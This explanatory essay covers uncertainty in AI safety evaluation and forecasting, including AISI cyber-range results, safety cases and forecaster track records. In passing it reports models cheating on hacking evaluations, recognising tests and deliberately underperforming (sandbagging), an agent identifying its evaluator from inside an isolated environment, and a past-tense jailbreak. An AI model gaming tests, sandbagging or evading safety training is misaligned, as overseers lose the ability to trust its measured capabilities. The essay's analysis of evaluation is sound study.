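Injuries are much more common than deaths, so researchers can measure their rate sooner. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), researchers at the driverless taxi company Waymo, compared 56.7 million miles that its cars had driven without a human at the wheel with human driving in the same cities. The cars had about 85% fewer crashes involving a serious injury. That is strong evidence about injuries, although it comes from the company itself. It couldn't establish whether the cars also cause fewer deaths,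 because the distance was only a fifth of what Kalra and Paddock had calculated was necessary. Waymo was already running a taxi service by then, so much of the evidence came after it had decided to put the cars on the road.

### The evaluation gap

The rule of three assumes that the tests resemble real use and that each one measures what it should. For general-purpose AI models, both assumptions often fail. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review backed by more than 30 countries and international organisations, calls the result an "evaluation gap": tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in use.

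Part of the gap comes from the benchmarks. A model can sometimes answer multiple-choice questions correctly by using a shortcut, without the skill the test is supposed to measure. It may also have seen the questions during training, and most developers don't track or disclose this. Once many models score near the maximum, the test no longer separates them. Models can also score points by cheating. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. A score obtained by exploiting a loophole overstates the skill being tested, though the ability to find loopholes may itself be a concern.

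A benchmark can measure a skill accurately without showing how a model behaves with real users. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers adjusted language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores stayed about the same. In a study of more than 300,000 real medical interactions, models with strong benchmark results still gave some clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers.

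Even a perfectly measured failure rate can mislead if the mix of questions in real use differs from the mix in the test. Suppose a model fails on 0.1% of routine questions and 5% of unusual ones. On a test with 90% routine questions, it fails 0.59% of the time. If half of the real questions are unusual, it fails 2.55% of the time, more than four times as often. The developer of a general-purpose model can't know in advance what mix of questions its users will ask.

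Testers also can't foresee every way a model might fail. Researchers found that they could get past some models' safety training just by putting a harmful request in the past tense. Random sampling is a poor way to look for such weaknesses, because people who want to misuse a model don't choose their requests at random. A model might refuse 999,999 out of a million harmful requests in a test, but if the one that worked keeps working, people can share it.

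Developers therefore also use red teams, groups of testers who deliberately look for failures. A red team can prove that a weakness exists. If it finds nothing, developers cannot use the rule of three to estimate the remaining risk, because the team's attempts were not a random sample. The outcome depends on who is on the team, its instructions and tools, and how many attempts it makes.

The British signals intelligence agency GCHQ describes the same difficulty in an interview with BCS, *Securing the age of AI*. It says that test environments inevitably differ from real operations and that testing every capability is unrealistic. One response is to keep testing after release, as *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* recommends. This gives evidence about actual use, but by then users are exposed to any failures the earlier tests missed.

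### When a model can do more than its test result

A failed test means that a model didn't complete a task with a particular prompt, set of tools and budget. It might succeed with a better prompt, better tools or a larger budget. Evaluators usually cap the number of tokens (words and parts of words) that a model reads and writes, because long runs cost money. AISI has found that raising these caps changes how capable models appear, how difficult a task they can finish and how fast the best models seem to be improving.

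In spring 2026, AISI capped models at 2.5 million tokens per task on a set of hacking problems. Even with this cap, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the longest ones. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that, according to AISI's researchers, success rates without the cap would have been too high for their method to give a reliable estimate. In a much harder test later that year, the median run of a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, used 73.1 million tokens. A cap of 2.5 million might well have made that model look incapable.

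AISI also tests models on simulated company networks, where an attack takes many steps. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that these tests can't show whether a model fails because it lacks hacking skill or because it can't keep to a plan over a long attack. If the problem is planning, a human partner or better software around the model might solve it. An institution therefore can't conclude from such a failure alone that the model is unable to hack.

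Some models can also recognise that they are being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, and that in experiments some have deliberately underperformed, known as sandbagging. In April 2026 AISI described an AI agent that identified the organisation by name from inside an isolated test environment, despite precautions against this.

Test results are weaker evidence if the model can recognise when it is being tested, and running more tests may not fix this. Suppose a model passes 300 tests but recognises 270 of them as tests, and that it might behave differently when it doesn't recognise one. Only the other 30 are evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use, so the 95% upper bound on its failure rate there is about 10% instead of 1%. If it recognised all 300, more tests of the same kind would add no evidence about ordinary use. Testers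 often don't know how many tests the model recognised.

A clean test result is weaker evidence of safety if the model recognised the test, but that recognition isn't evidence of danger, and it would be a mistake to discard every clean result because of it. A model can recognise a test and still do exactly what it would have done otherwise. Bengio and colleagues also caution that odd behaviour in experiments may not carry over to real use.

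The evaluation gap therefore leads to errors in both directions. Benchmarks often overstate how useful a model will be at work, while low budgets, weak prompts and sandbagging can make it look less dangerous than it is. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

### A test that was meant to last

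A claim that AI can't do something can go out of date within months. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of a 32-step attack on a weakly defended company network. According to AISI, it succeeded in three of ten attempts, and the next best model completed an average of 16 steps. AISI then built harder simulations. The hardest, Zero Energy, represents a fictional company doing sensitive research. It has much stronger security, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in.

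The cybersecurity simulation Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that two OpenAI models had solved it the first time AISI used it. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it completed, and an unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth. The median cost of a successful run was $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

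The rule of three can be reversed to give a lower bound on a success rate. A model with a true success rate below 78% would win 12 out of 12 attempts less than 5% of the time, so at 95% confidence, GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate under these conditions is at least 78%. By the same arithmetic, a few failed attempts are weak evidence of inability. A model that fails ten out of ten attempts could still have a success rate of up to 26%, which might be enough for an attacker who can keep trying.

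An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed Zero Energy every time. In July it had been the best of the models AISI compared on The Last Ones. A company that judged its defences by the best model available that summer could reasonably have concluded that AI could not break into a well-protected network on its own. The finding about GPT-5.6 Sol may still be true, but the company would need to know about all the models attackers can use, and by December the set of available models had changed.

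Estimates of the pace of change have also gone out of date quickly. AISI measures the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete, based on how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, and by May two new models had significantly outperformed that trend too. AISI said it didn't know whether this was a one-off jump or a new, faster trend.

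### What the set-up error changes

A misconfigured network router complicates the Zero Energy result because it let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the company's outer ones. The models still had no passwords, but they started from roughly the position of an intruder who had already got inside. AISI plans to correct the configuration and test models from both starting positions.

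The error makes the result much weaker evidence that the models could break in from outside. It doesn't explain why the two Astra models succeeded where GPT-5.6 Sol failed, since the older model presumably had the same advantage. It strengthens the finding about GPT-5.6 Sol, which couldn't finish the attack even with that advantage. The error also shows that people can misconfigure a complicated test environment even with expert help. AISI had built this one with a specialist security company, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber defence agency, had helped review its security design.

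Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists many other differences from a real attack. The models ran without their usual safeguards, and the network had automated protection but no security staff or AI system to respond to an intrusion. One of Windows' built-in defences was off because it didn't work well with the simulation. The network was small, with no real users and no cloud services, whereas most organisations depend on the cloud.

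AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). This is consistent with the caveats because it refers to what the models are capable of. More computing power, better software around the models or a human guide could all improve their performance. But a test without defenders could easily overstate how often the models would succeed against a company with an alert security team.

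Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation or evade a capable security team. But Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* notes that the simulated network may have been more secure than many real ones. Haigh thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British companies' networks on their own.

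He advised treating any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. He also expected models with similar abilities to become freely downloadable during 2027, because AISI's work suggests that downloadable models lag the best ones by four to six months. An organisation that relies on the safeguards in OpenAI's products to keep these abilities from attackers may therefore have only a few months before it needs another reason to believe it is safe.

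### Building a safety case

Before releasing a model, a developer has to combine many uncertain findings into one decision. It can do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines how to put a number on confidence in such an argument. It starts from a template for an "inability" case, in which the developer argues that a model lacks the ability to cause serious harm through cyberattacks. A developer whose model has that ability would need a different argument, for example that its controls would prevent the harm.

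Barrett and colleagues used Assurance 2.0, a method that Bloomfield and Rushby developed for safety cases in general. The method divides a broad claim, such as "deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk", into narrower claims until each one rests directly on evidence.

One part of the example, with invented details, concerns new types of attack that nobody could have tested for. The developer claims that if such an attack appears, it will detect the attack and take the model offline within seven days. Three narrower claims support this:

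- Monitoring will detect every new type of attack within one day.
- Staff will update the safety case within five days of that.
- The developer will switch the model off within one day of learning that its safety claim no longer holds.

The days add up to seven, but the conclusion doesn't quite follow, because there could be delays between the stages. Assurance 2.0 requires the authors to write down the missing assumption that each stage starts as soon as the previous one ends. Evidence also depends on assumptions. For instance, a successful shutdown drill supports the last claim only if it was similar enough to a real emergency.

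The next stage is to challenge the argument with specific doubts, which Assurance 2.0 calls "defeaters". One defeater is that managers might ignore the shutdown procedure when following it would cost the company a lot of money. Another is that attackers try to hide what they do, so detection could take much longer than a day. If a defeater turns out to be right, the system or the argument has to change. The main claim counts as unsupported until the defeater is resolved.

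Barrett and colleagues want the people who wrote the safety case, co-workers who didn't work on it, and outsiders to look for defeaters, because a team that is building a case for safety is likely to favour evidence that supports it. They mention an external review of a missile defence system that found a risk of accidental launch. In the final stage, the developer lists the minor doubts that remain and decides whether to accept the risks they carry.

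### Turning the argument into a number

Only an argument that has survived this scrutiny gets a probability. The seven-day example consists of three judgements about evidence and four assumptions. The simplest way to combine these seven parts is to multiply their probabilities, which is correct if they are independent. Assurance 2.0 also offers a more cautious method that adds up the doubt in each part and subtracts the total from 100%.

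For illustration, Barrett and colleagues assumed that the evidence made the claims about detection, updating and shutdown 60%, 90% and 80% likely. Multiplying these probabilities and allowing for doubts about the four assumptions gave about 20% confidence in the seven-day claim. The cautious method, which adds up the doubts, gave zero because they totalled more than 100%. To reach 95% overall by either method, each of the seven parts would need to be about 99.3% certain, and the seven-day claim is only a small part of a full safety case.

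The same thing happens in any long argument where every step has to be right. If an argument has ten independent steps and each is 95% certain, overall confidence is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The table gives the results of both methods for arguments of different lengths.

| Steps | 95% each, multiplied | 95% each, doubts added | 99% each, multiplied | 99% each, doubts added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 75% | 95% | 95% |
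| 10 | 60% | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| 20 | 36% | 0% | 82% | 80% |
| 50 | 8% | 0% | 61% | 50% |

The steps in a real argument are rarely independent. For example, the same overworked team might be responsible for both monitoring and shutdown. If ten steps are each 95% certain and all stand or fall together, the whole argument is 95% certain. If no two steps can fail at the same time, it is only 50% certain. The 60% is a value between these extremes, and the cautious method gives the lower one. (The paper says that adding the doubts is exact when they are independent, but it is exact only when no two of them can be true at once.)

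Multiplication can also penalise careful work. An author who splits one vague step into five explicit ones has five numbers to multiply instead of one, so the product may fall even though the argument is clearer. Assurance 2.0 allows authors to correct for this by adjusting the result by hand, but these adjustments are subjective.

A better way to raise confidence is to add a separate argument, as physicists did for the Large Hadron Collider. If two independent arguments each have a 60% chance of being sound, and either would be enough, the chance that at least one is sound is 1 − 0.4², or 84%. To argue that a model is unable to cause serious harm, a developer might use the model's test results as one argument and, as another, evidence that an attack would fail against the systems the model could reach even if it were capable of attempting one.

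Being 60% confident in a safety case doesn't imply a 40% chance of disaster, because the system may be safe even if the argument is wrong. Likewise, a risk may be very low even if the argument for that estimate is flawed.

### Where the probabilities come from

The Delphi method is one established way to estimate the probability for each step. Experts give estimates separately, see a summary of everyone's answers and then revise their own. Barrett and colleagues tried this with 50 copies of the language model GPT-4o-mini in place of human experts. They assigned the copies 40 roles, such as economist or policy analyst, and ran up to five rounds, stopping early if the estimates were close enough. The final figure was an average weighted towards copies whose answers had changed less between rounds.

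The researchers first tried the method on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus about events after the model's training data ended. Its probabilities were better calibrated than those of the site's users, though less extreme. They then asked about doubts in the cyber safety case. The panel gave a 71% chance that cyber risks would outpace monitoring, a 67% chance that developers would have incentives not to shut a model down, and only a 19% chance that a model would scheme to get around its training. When they repeated the whole procedure ten times, the answers typically varied by four to seven percentage points.

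This consistency is weaker evidence than it looks, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. If their errors correlated at 0.68, as in the study of prediction markets, the 50 copies would be equivalent to about 1.5 independent forecasters. The test on Metaculus questions provides some evidence that the method works for ordinary news events. It provides much less evidence that the method can predict whether a company would switch off a profitable model, because there are few past cases to learn from.

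Some parts of the case could not be quantified. Assurance 2.0 doesn't specify how strong the evidence for a claim must be, so the developer has to choose a threshold. The risk from entirely new attacks was even harder to quantify, because nobody can test a model on attacks that don't exist yet. The example relied on monitoring instead. But to decide whether gaps in the monitoring are acceptable, the developer would have to estimate the harm these unknown attacks could do if the monitoring missed them.

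### Whether the numbers are worth having

Many safety specialists consider these figures falsely precise. In interviews cited by Barrett and colleagues, 13 of 19 practitioners viewed numerical confidence methods negatively and only one viewed them positively. Some doubted that anyone could reliably reduce a complicated body of evidence to one number. Graydon and Holloway reviewed earlier methods and found that proponents had mostly illustrated them with examples instead of testing them, and that some of the methods could produce implausible results.

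The objection is right about the final figure. If experts can't tell whether a step is 90% or 99% certain, then the combined confidence in ten such steps could be anything from 35% to 90%. A developer that announced "we are 87% confident that this model is safe" on this basis would be overprecise in Moore and Healy's sense. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves say the absolute values mean little and people should use them only for comparisons.

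Comparing the figures can still be useful because it shows which step most needs work. In the seven-day example, the 60% for detection is the lowest of the three figures for evidence. Raising it to 90% would increase the overall confidence from about 20% to 30%, while raising the 90% for updating the safety case to 99% would increase it only to about 22%. Detection would still be the weakest of the three if its true figure were 75%, so the developer can choose to improve its monitoring first without putting much trust in any of the numbers. If the argument were written without numbers, a reader might take all three claims to be equally well supported.

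The ranking is unreliable when the estimates are close together, and it covers only the steps that somebody has written down. The order of work can also change once the effort of each check is considered. Barrett and colleagues suggest starting with doubts that are likely to be right and take little effort to investigate, because a quick check may show that the system needs to change before anyone spends months on the rest of the case. For the shutdown claim, such a check might be an unannounced drill in which the managers who would lose money have to make the decision.

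## Errors in forecasts of what AI can do and what it will change

Governments and employers have to rely on forecasts of AI's effect on the labour market and of what future models will be able to do, because neither can be tested in advance. Some of these forecasts can now be checked, and people have confidently overestimated AI as well as underestimated it. In July 2025, researchers reported that AI had slowed down a group of programmers who thought it was speeding them up. In the same month, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an outcome that a group of highly rated forecasters had given a 2.3% chance.

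### Programmers who thought AI had made them faster

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial run by METR, a nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do. The researchers gave 16 experienced programmers 246 tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

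Before starting, the programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut their time by 20%, but AI had increased it by 19%.

With so few people, the size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. But even at 2%, the task would take 102 minutes, far from 80. METR therefore considered the misjudgement a more robust finding than the slowdown, which it suspected might not hold for other ways of working or later models. The programmers barely corrected their expectations after doing the work, perhaps because they did each task only once and couldn't see how long it would have taken the other way.

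### Why the 2025 result is out of date

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. It included ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimates that the returning programmers took 18% less time when they could use AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new recruits, it estimates 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on the time either group took.

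The true saving was probably larger. Some programmers refused to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of those who did join said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI.

If programmers hold back tasks that AI speeds up, a trial will underestimate how much time AI saves. Suppose ten tasks would each take ten hours without AI, and AI halves the time for five of them but doesn't change the rest. The true saving is 25%. If programmers hold back four of the five tasks that AI speeds up, the remaining six take 55 hours instead of 60, and the measured saving is only 8%.

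METR thinks AI probably sped programmers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much. The 19% slowdown was measured with tools from early 2025, so citing it as the effect of AI on programming today is a mistake. Replacing it with "18% faster" would be a mistake too, because the interval is wide and the sample excludes many of the keenest users. Those users' reports of huge gains don't settle the question either, because the first group misjudged AI's effect on their own speed by a wide margin.

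### Radiologists, and the step from ability to effect

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that software would outperform radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. But American radiology programmes offered a record 1,208 training places in 2025, 4% more than in 2024, Deena Mousa reported in the magazine Works in Progress. The New York Times reported the same year that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had more than 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016. Hinton told the paper that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

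His advice combined a forecast about ability with a forecast about jobs, and the second can fail even if the first comes true. If software cut the time a radiologist spends on each scan by 30%, and cheaper, faster readings led doctors to order 50% more scans, the total work would be 0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05 times what it was, and hospitals would need slightly more radiologists. Radiologists also do work other than reading scans. The employment figures therefore show that the advice was bad, but they are weak evidence of how well software reads scans. The effects of following the advice would have been hard to reverse, because it takes many years to train a radiologist.

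Programming shows a similar gap. Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard studied more than 700 software companies up to March 2026. After the companies introduced AI agents, they produced 30% more code on average but had no statistically significant increase in software releases, according to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*. Each proposed change took 49% longer to get through human review. Releases may still have changed, and companies may learn to review faster. But a forecaster who correctly predicted the increase in code could still have been wrong about the number of releases.

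*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) asked several groups to predict the American economy under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. Experts expected growth of around 4% a year in that scenario, compared with a median forecast of 2.5% when no scenario was assumed. They also expected the share of adults in the labour force to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, and attributed about half of the fall, or some 10 million jobs, to AI. Most of the economists' disagreement about long-run outcomes came from different beliefs about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less from beliefs about how soon it would arrive, so even a perfect forecast of AI's abilities would leave much of the argument about jobs unresolved.

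### The 2022 tournament

Forecasts of what AI will be able to do have often been too low. In 2022, 169 people answered 172 questions in the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were experts in AI, climate, nuclear weapons or disease, and others were "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions about world events. The answers to 38 of the questions are now known. The table shows the chances participants gave to four AI results that did occur, from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

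| Result that occurred | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If the four results were independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four, and the experts' figures about 1 in 500. But the results were closely linked, since one general improvement in language models could produce them all. With the strongest possible link, the chance of all four could be as high as the smallest figure in each column, which is 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. The table is therefore evidence of one large mistake about the pace of AI rather than four separate mistakes.

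Counting only events that happened also makes whoever gave the higher forecasts look more accurate. The same experts were less accurate than the superforecasters on green technology, where progress was slower than either group expected. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among the superforecasters and $3.50 among the experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. Expecting fast progress helped the experts on AI but hurt them on climate technology, and the two groups were about equally accurate across all the resolved questions.

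### A 60% forecast and the mathematics of autumn 2026

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a monthly survey of experts from industry, universities and policy organisations. One question concerned the Millennium Prize problems, seven mathematics problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. Mathematicians had solved only one. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve another, or substantially help to, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance above 81% and a quarter put it below 30%. They answered between 18 August and 15 September 2025 (Forecasting Research Institute, *Wave 2*, 2025).

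On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down in finite time. An unreleased AI system produced the proof, and OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) includes a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. He found the proof with Claude, and it runs to 17 million lines of Lean. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two groups of Lean specialists certified it a day later.

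The 60% forecast has a Brier penalty of 0.16, compared with 0.04 for an expert who said 81% and 0.49 for one who said 30%. The median expert was right that a solution was more likely than not, but probably expected it much later. If the chance were the same every year, 60% by 2040 would mean about 6% a year. According to a news summary by Bazir, the panel's forecast for 2030 was 20%, or about 4% a year. An event with a 4% to 6% chance happens about one time in twenty, so this one early success doesn't prove that the panel was badly calibrated.

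Later forecasts did worse, although their makers had more recent evidence. Superforecasters gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would fall by the end of 2026, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The penalty for that forecast is 0.81. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis. OpenAI's staff had set their system to work on all six open problems, and the researcher Noam Brown said, "We didn't expect it to solve any", as quoted in The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). The company expected too little of its system, even though AI companies have an obvious reason to exaggerate what their products will do.

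The wording of a question can matter as much as the forecast. A question about who will win the prize money would still be open, because the Clay Mathematics Institute's rules require a correct proof and broad acceptance based on understanding. The institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), published on 4 December, describes its evaluation process as "unhurried". Two people who agreed about everything AI would do could have given very different answers to "Will AI prove it by 2027?" and "Will anyone have the prize by 2027?"

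### How the panel has changed its mind

By spring 2026, before either proof, the panel had raised its forecasts a little. Its forecasts use a scale, devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, on which level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the average level that experts expected AI to reach by 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The superforecasters' average rose more, from 7.50 to 7.89. But while 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level, 11% lowered theirs by that much.

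The panel's short-term forecasts about AI's abilities needed bigger corrections. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The forecast for 2026 was therefore too low by around the start of that year. GPT-5.2 solved five of only 15 problems, and a different set might have given a lower score.

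In the spring survey, experts also predicted the length of software task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. Their median was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

The panel defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI system that outperforms nine in ten professionals at nearly all the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming they would agree by then, the median expert put the chance of agreement at 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Together, these answers imply roughly a 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% chance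 by 2050, so it would be wrong to report that the experts think AGI is more likely than not by then.

The question also has forecasters predict what the panel will say, which can differ from what AI will do. Someone who expects AGI in 2040 but thinks the other panellists will be slow to acknowledge it should give a later date. Comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* show that the institute corrected its description of an earlier question of this kind after readers pointed out the difference.

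Behind these medians, the experts are far apart. A quarter of them think that drugs discovered with AI will bring in most of the revenue from newly approved American drugs in 2040, and another quarter think the share will be below 10%. Murphy and colleagues divide the total spread of the forecasts into two parts:

total variance = average variance within each expert's own forecast + variance between experts.

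Across all the questions where experts could give a range, the experts' own uncertainty accounted for 49% of the variance and disagreement between them for 51%. The width of a range is proportional to the square root of the variance, so a typical expert's range is only about 70% (√0.49) as wide as the whole panel's. An official who consults one expert will therefore tend to get too narrow a range, even if that expert is frank about being unsure.

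### Patel and Erdil on timing

Two well-informed people saw the same year of AI progress and made forecasts about a decade apart. One of them, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, would have said earlier in 2026 that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on 13 November 2026, Patel instead expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because of how quickly it advanced in mathematics.

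Two weeks later Patel published *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, in which the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that rapid improvement would make AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. AI could beat every expert years before it did every job, so the two views are closer than the dates suggest.

Forecasters differ mainly on how much AI's success in one field implies about its success in others. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, people who think tests are a poor guide to real work, such as Erdil, can expect AI to arrive late without expecting slow progress on those tests.

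The Riemann proof is consistent with two views of how widely AI's abilities will extend. The AI safety advocate Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that the methods behind the proof should work for anything with a definite test of success, including making AI better at building AI. Understanding AI raises the possibility that the ability hardly extends beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and programming, and that a model could solve the hardest problems yet struggle to plan a wedding. A computer can check whether a Lean proof is valid without waiting for anything to happen in the world. Few jobs offer feedback that quick and clear, but parts of AI research do, which is a reason to expect faster progress there than in most work. Anthropic already has a safety threshold for AI-accelerated research that can apply based on a forecast alone.

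Waiting until 2029 won't fully settle who had the better judgement. Suppose you trust two forecasters equally, and they give the same event probabilities of 60% and 20%. If the event happens, the odds that the first forecaster has the better judgement become 60 to 20, or a 75% probability. If it doesn't, the odds become 80 to 40 in favour of the second, or 67%. Either result should shift your trust, but not enough to ignore the forecaster who did worse.

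### What a forecasting record can show

Telling poor calibration from bad luck takes many questions. If someone gives a 10% chance to each of ten unrelated events, three or more will happen about 7% of the time even if the forecaster is perfectly calibrated. If 30 out of 100 such events happened, that would practically rule out luck. Questions about AI are seldom unrelated, as the tournament's benchmarks showed, so a hundred of them may provide only as much evidence as a far smaller number of unrelated questions.

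Even a good forecasting record may not help with the question people most want answered. In a survey that began in late 2024, 421 people predicted where AI would be at the end of 2025. Half of them expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every job better and more cheaply than people. The table gives some of Epoch AI's results.

| | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
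| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters were close on some tests and too low or too high on others. They were much less accurate on revenue and public concern, which again suggests that AI's effects are harder to predict than its abilities. Those who expected machines to surpass humans at every job by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it later, so a year of results gave no reason to prefer either view.

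In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions had almost no correlation with how likely they thought various long-term catastrophes were. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. Such formulas do well over a few years because most things carry on as they were. The long-term questions are largely about whether AI will break existing trends, so skill at short-term questions needn't carry over to them.

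A forecasting record is good evidence about new cases only if they resemble the old ones. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions from four forecasting platforms. Overall, events happened about as often as the forecasts implied, but the forecasts had consistent errors in some of the areas with the gravest consequences. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI forecasters now match or beat the best people on ordinary questions, but that it is still unknown how quickly their accuracy falls off on other kinds. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on questions of the form "if this happens, how likely is that?", which are mostly the kind policymakers need answered.

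Combining forecasts helps. In the tournament, the group's median answer was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but it was still no more accurate than the formula that continued the trend.

### How much wider the ranges should be

The Brier score can show when less extreme forecasts are better. The superforecasters gave an average of about 10% to the four AI results that occurred. If they had said 30%, the penalty for each event that happened would have fallen from 0.81 to 0.49, but the penalty for each one that didn't would have risen from 0.01 to 0.09. A forecast of 30% therefore scores better on average only if such events happen more than 20% of the time. The results since 2022 suggest that leaps in AI's abilities do. But the tournament also asked many questions about unlikely disasters that did not occur, which is a reason not to raise every 10% forecast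 to 30%.

Raising every AI forecast would have improved the predictions about Olympiad medals, hacking and revenue, but worsened those about radiologists, public concern and programmers' speed in early 2025. An institution can instead plan for a wider range of outcomes in both directions. A hospital planning its radiology department for 2035 could prepare both for needing a third fewer radiologists and for needing a third more, and check each year whether the workload is rising or falling.

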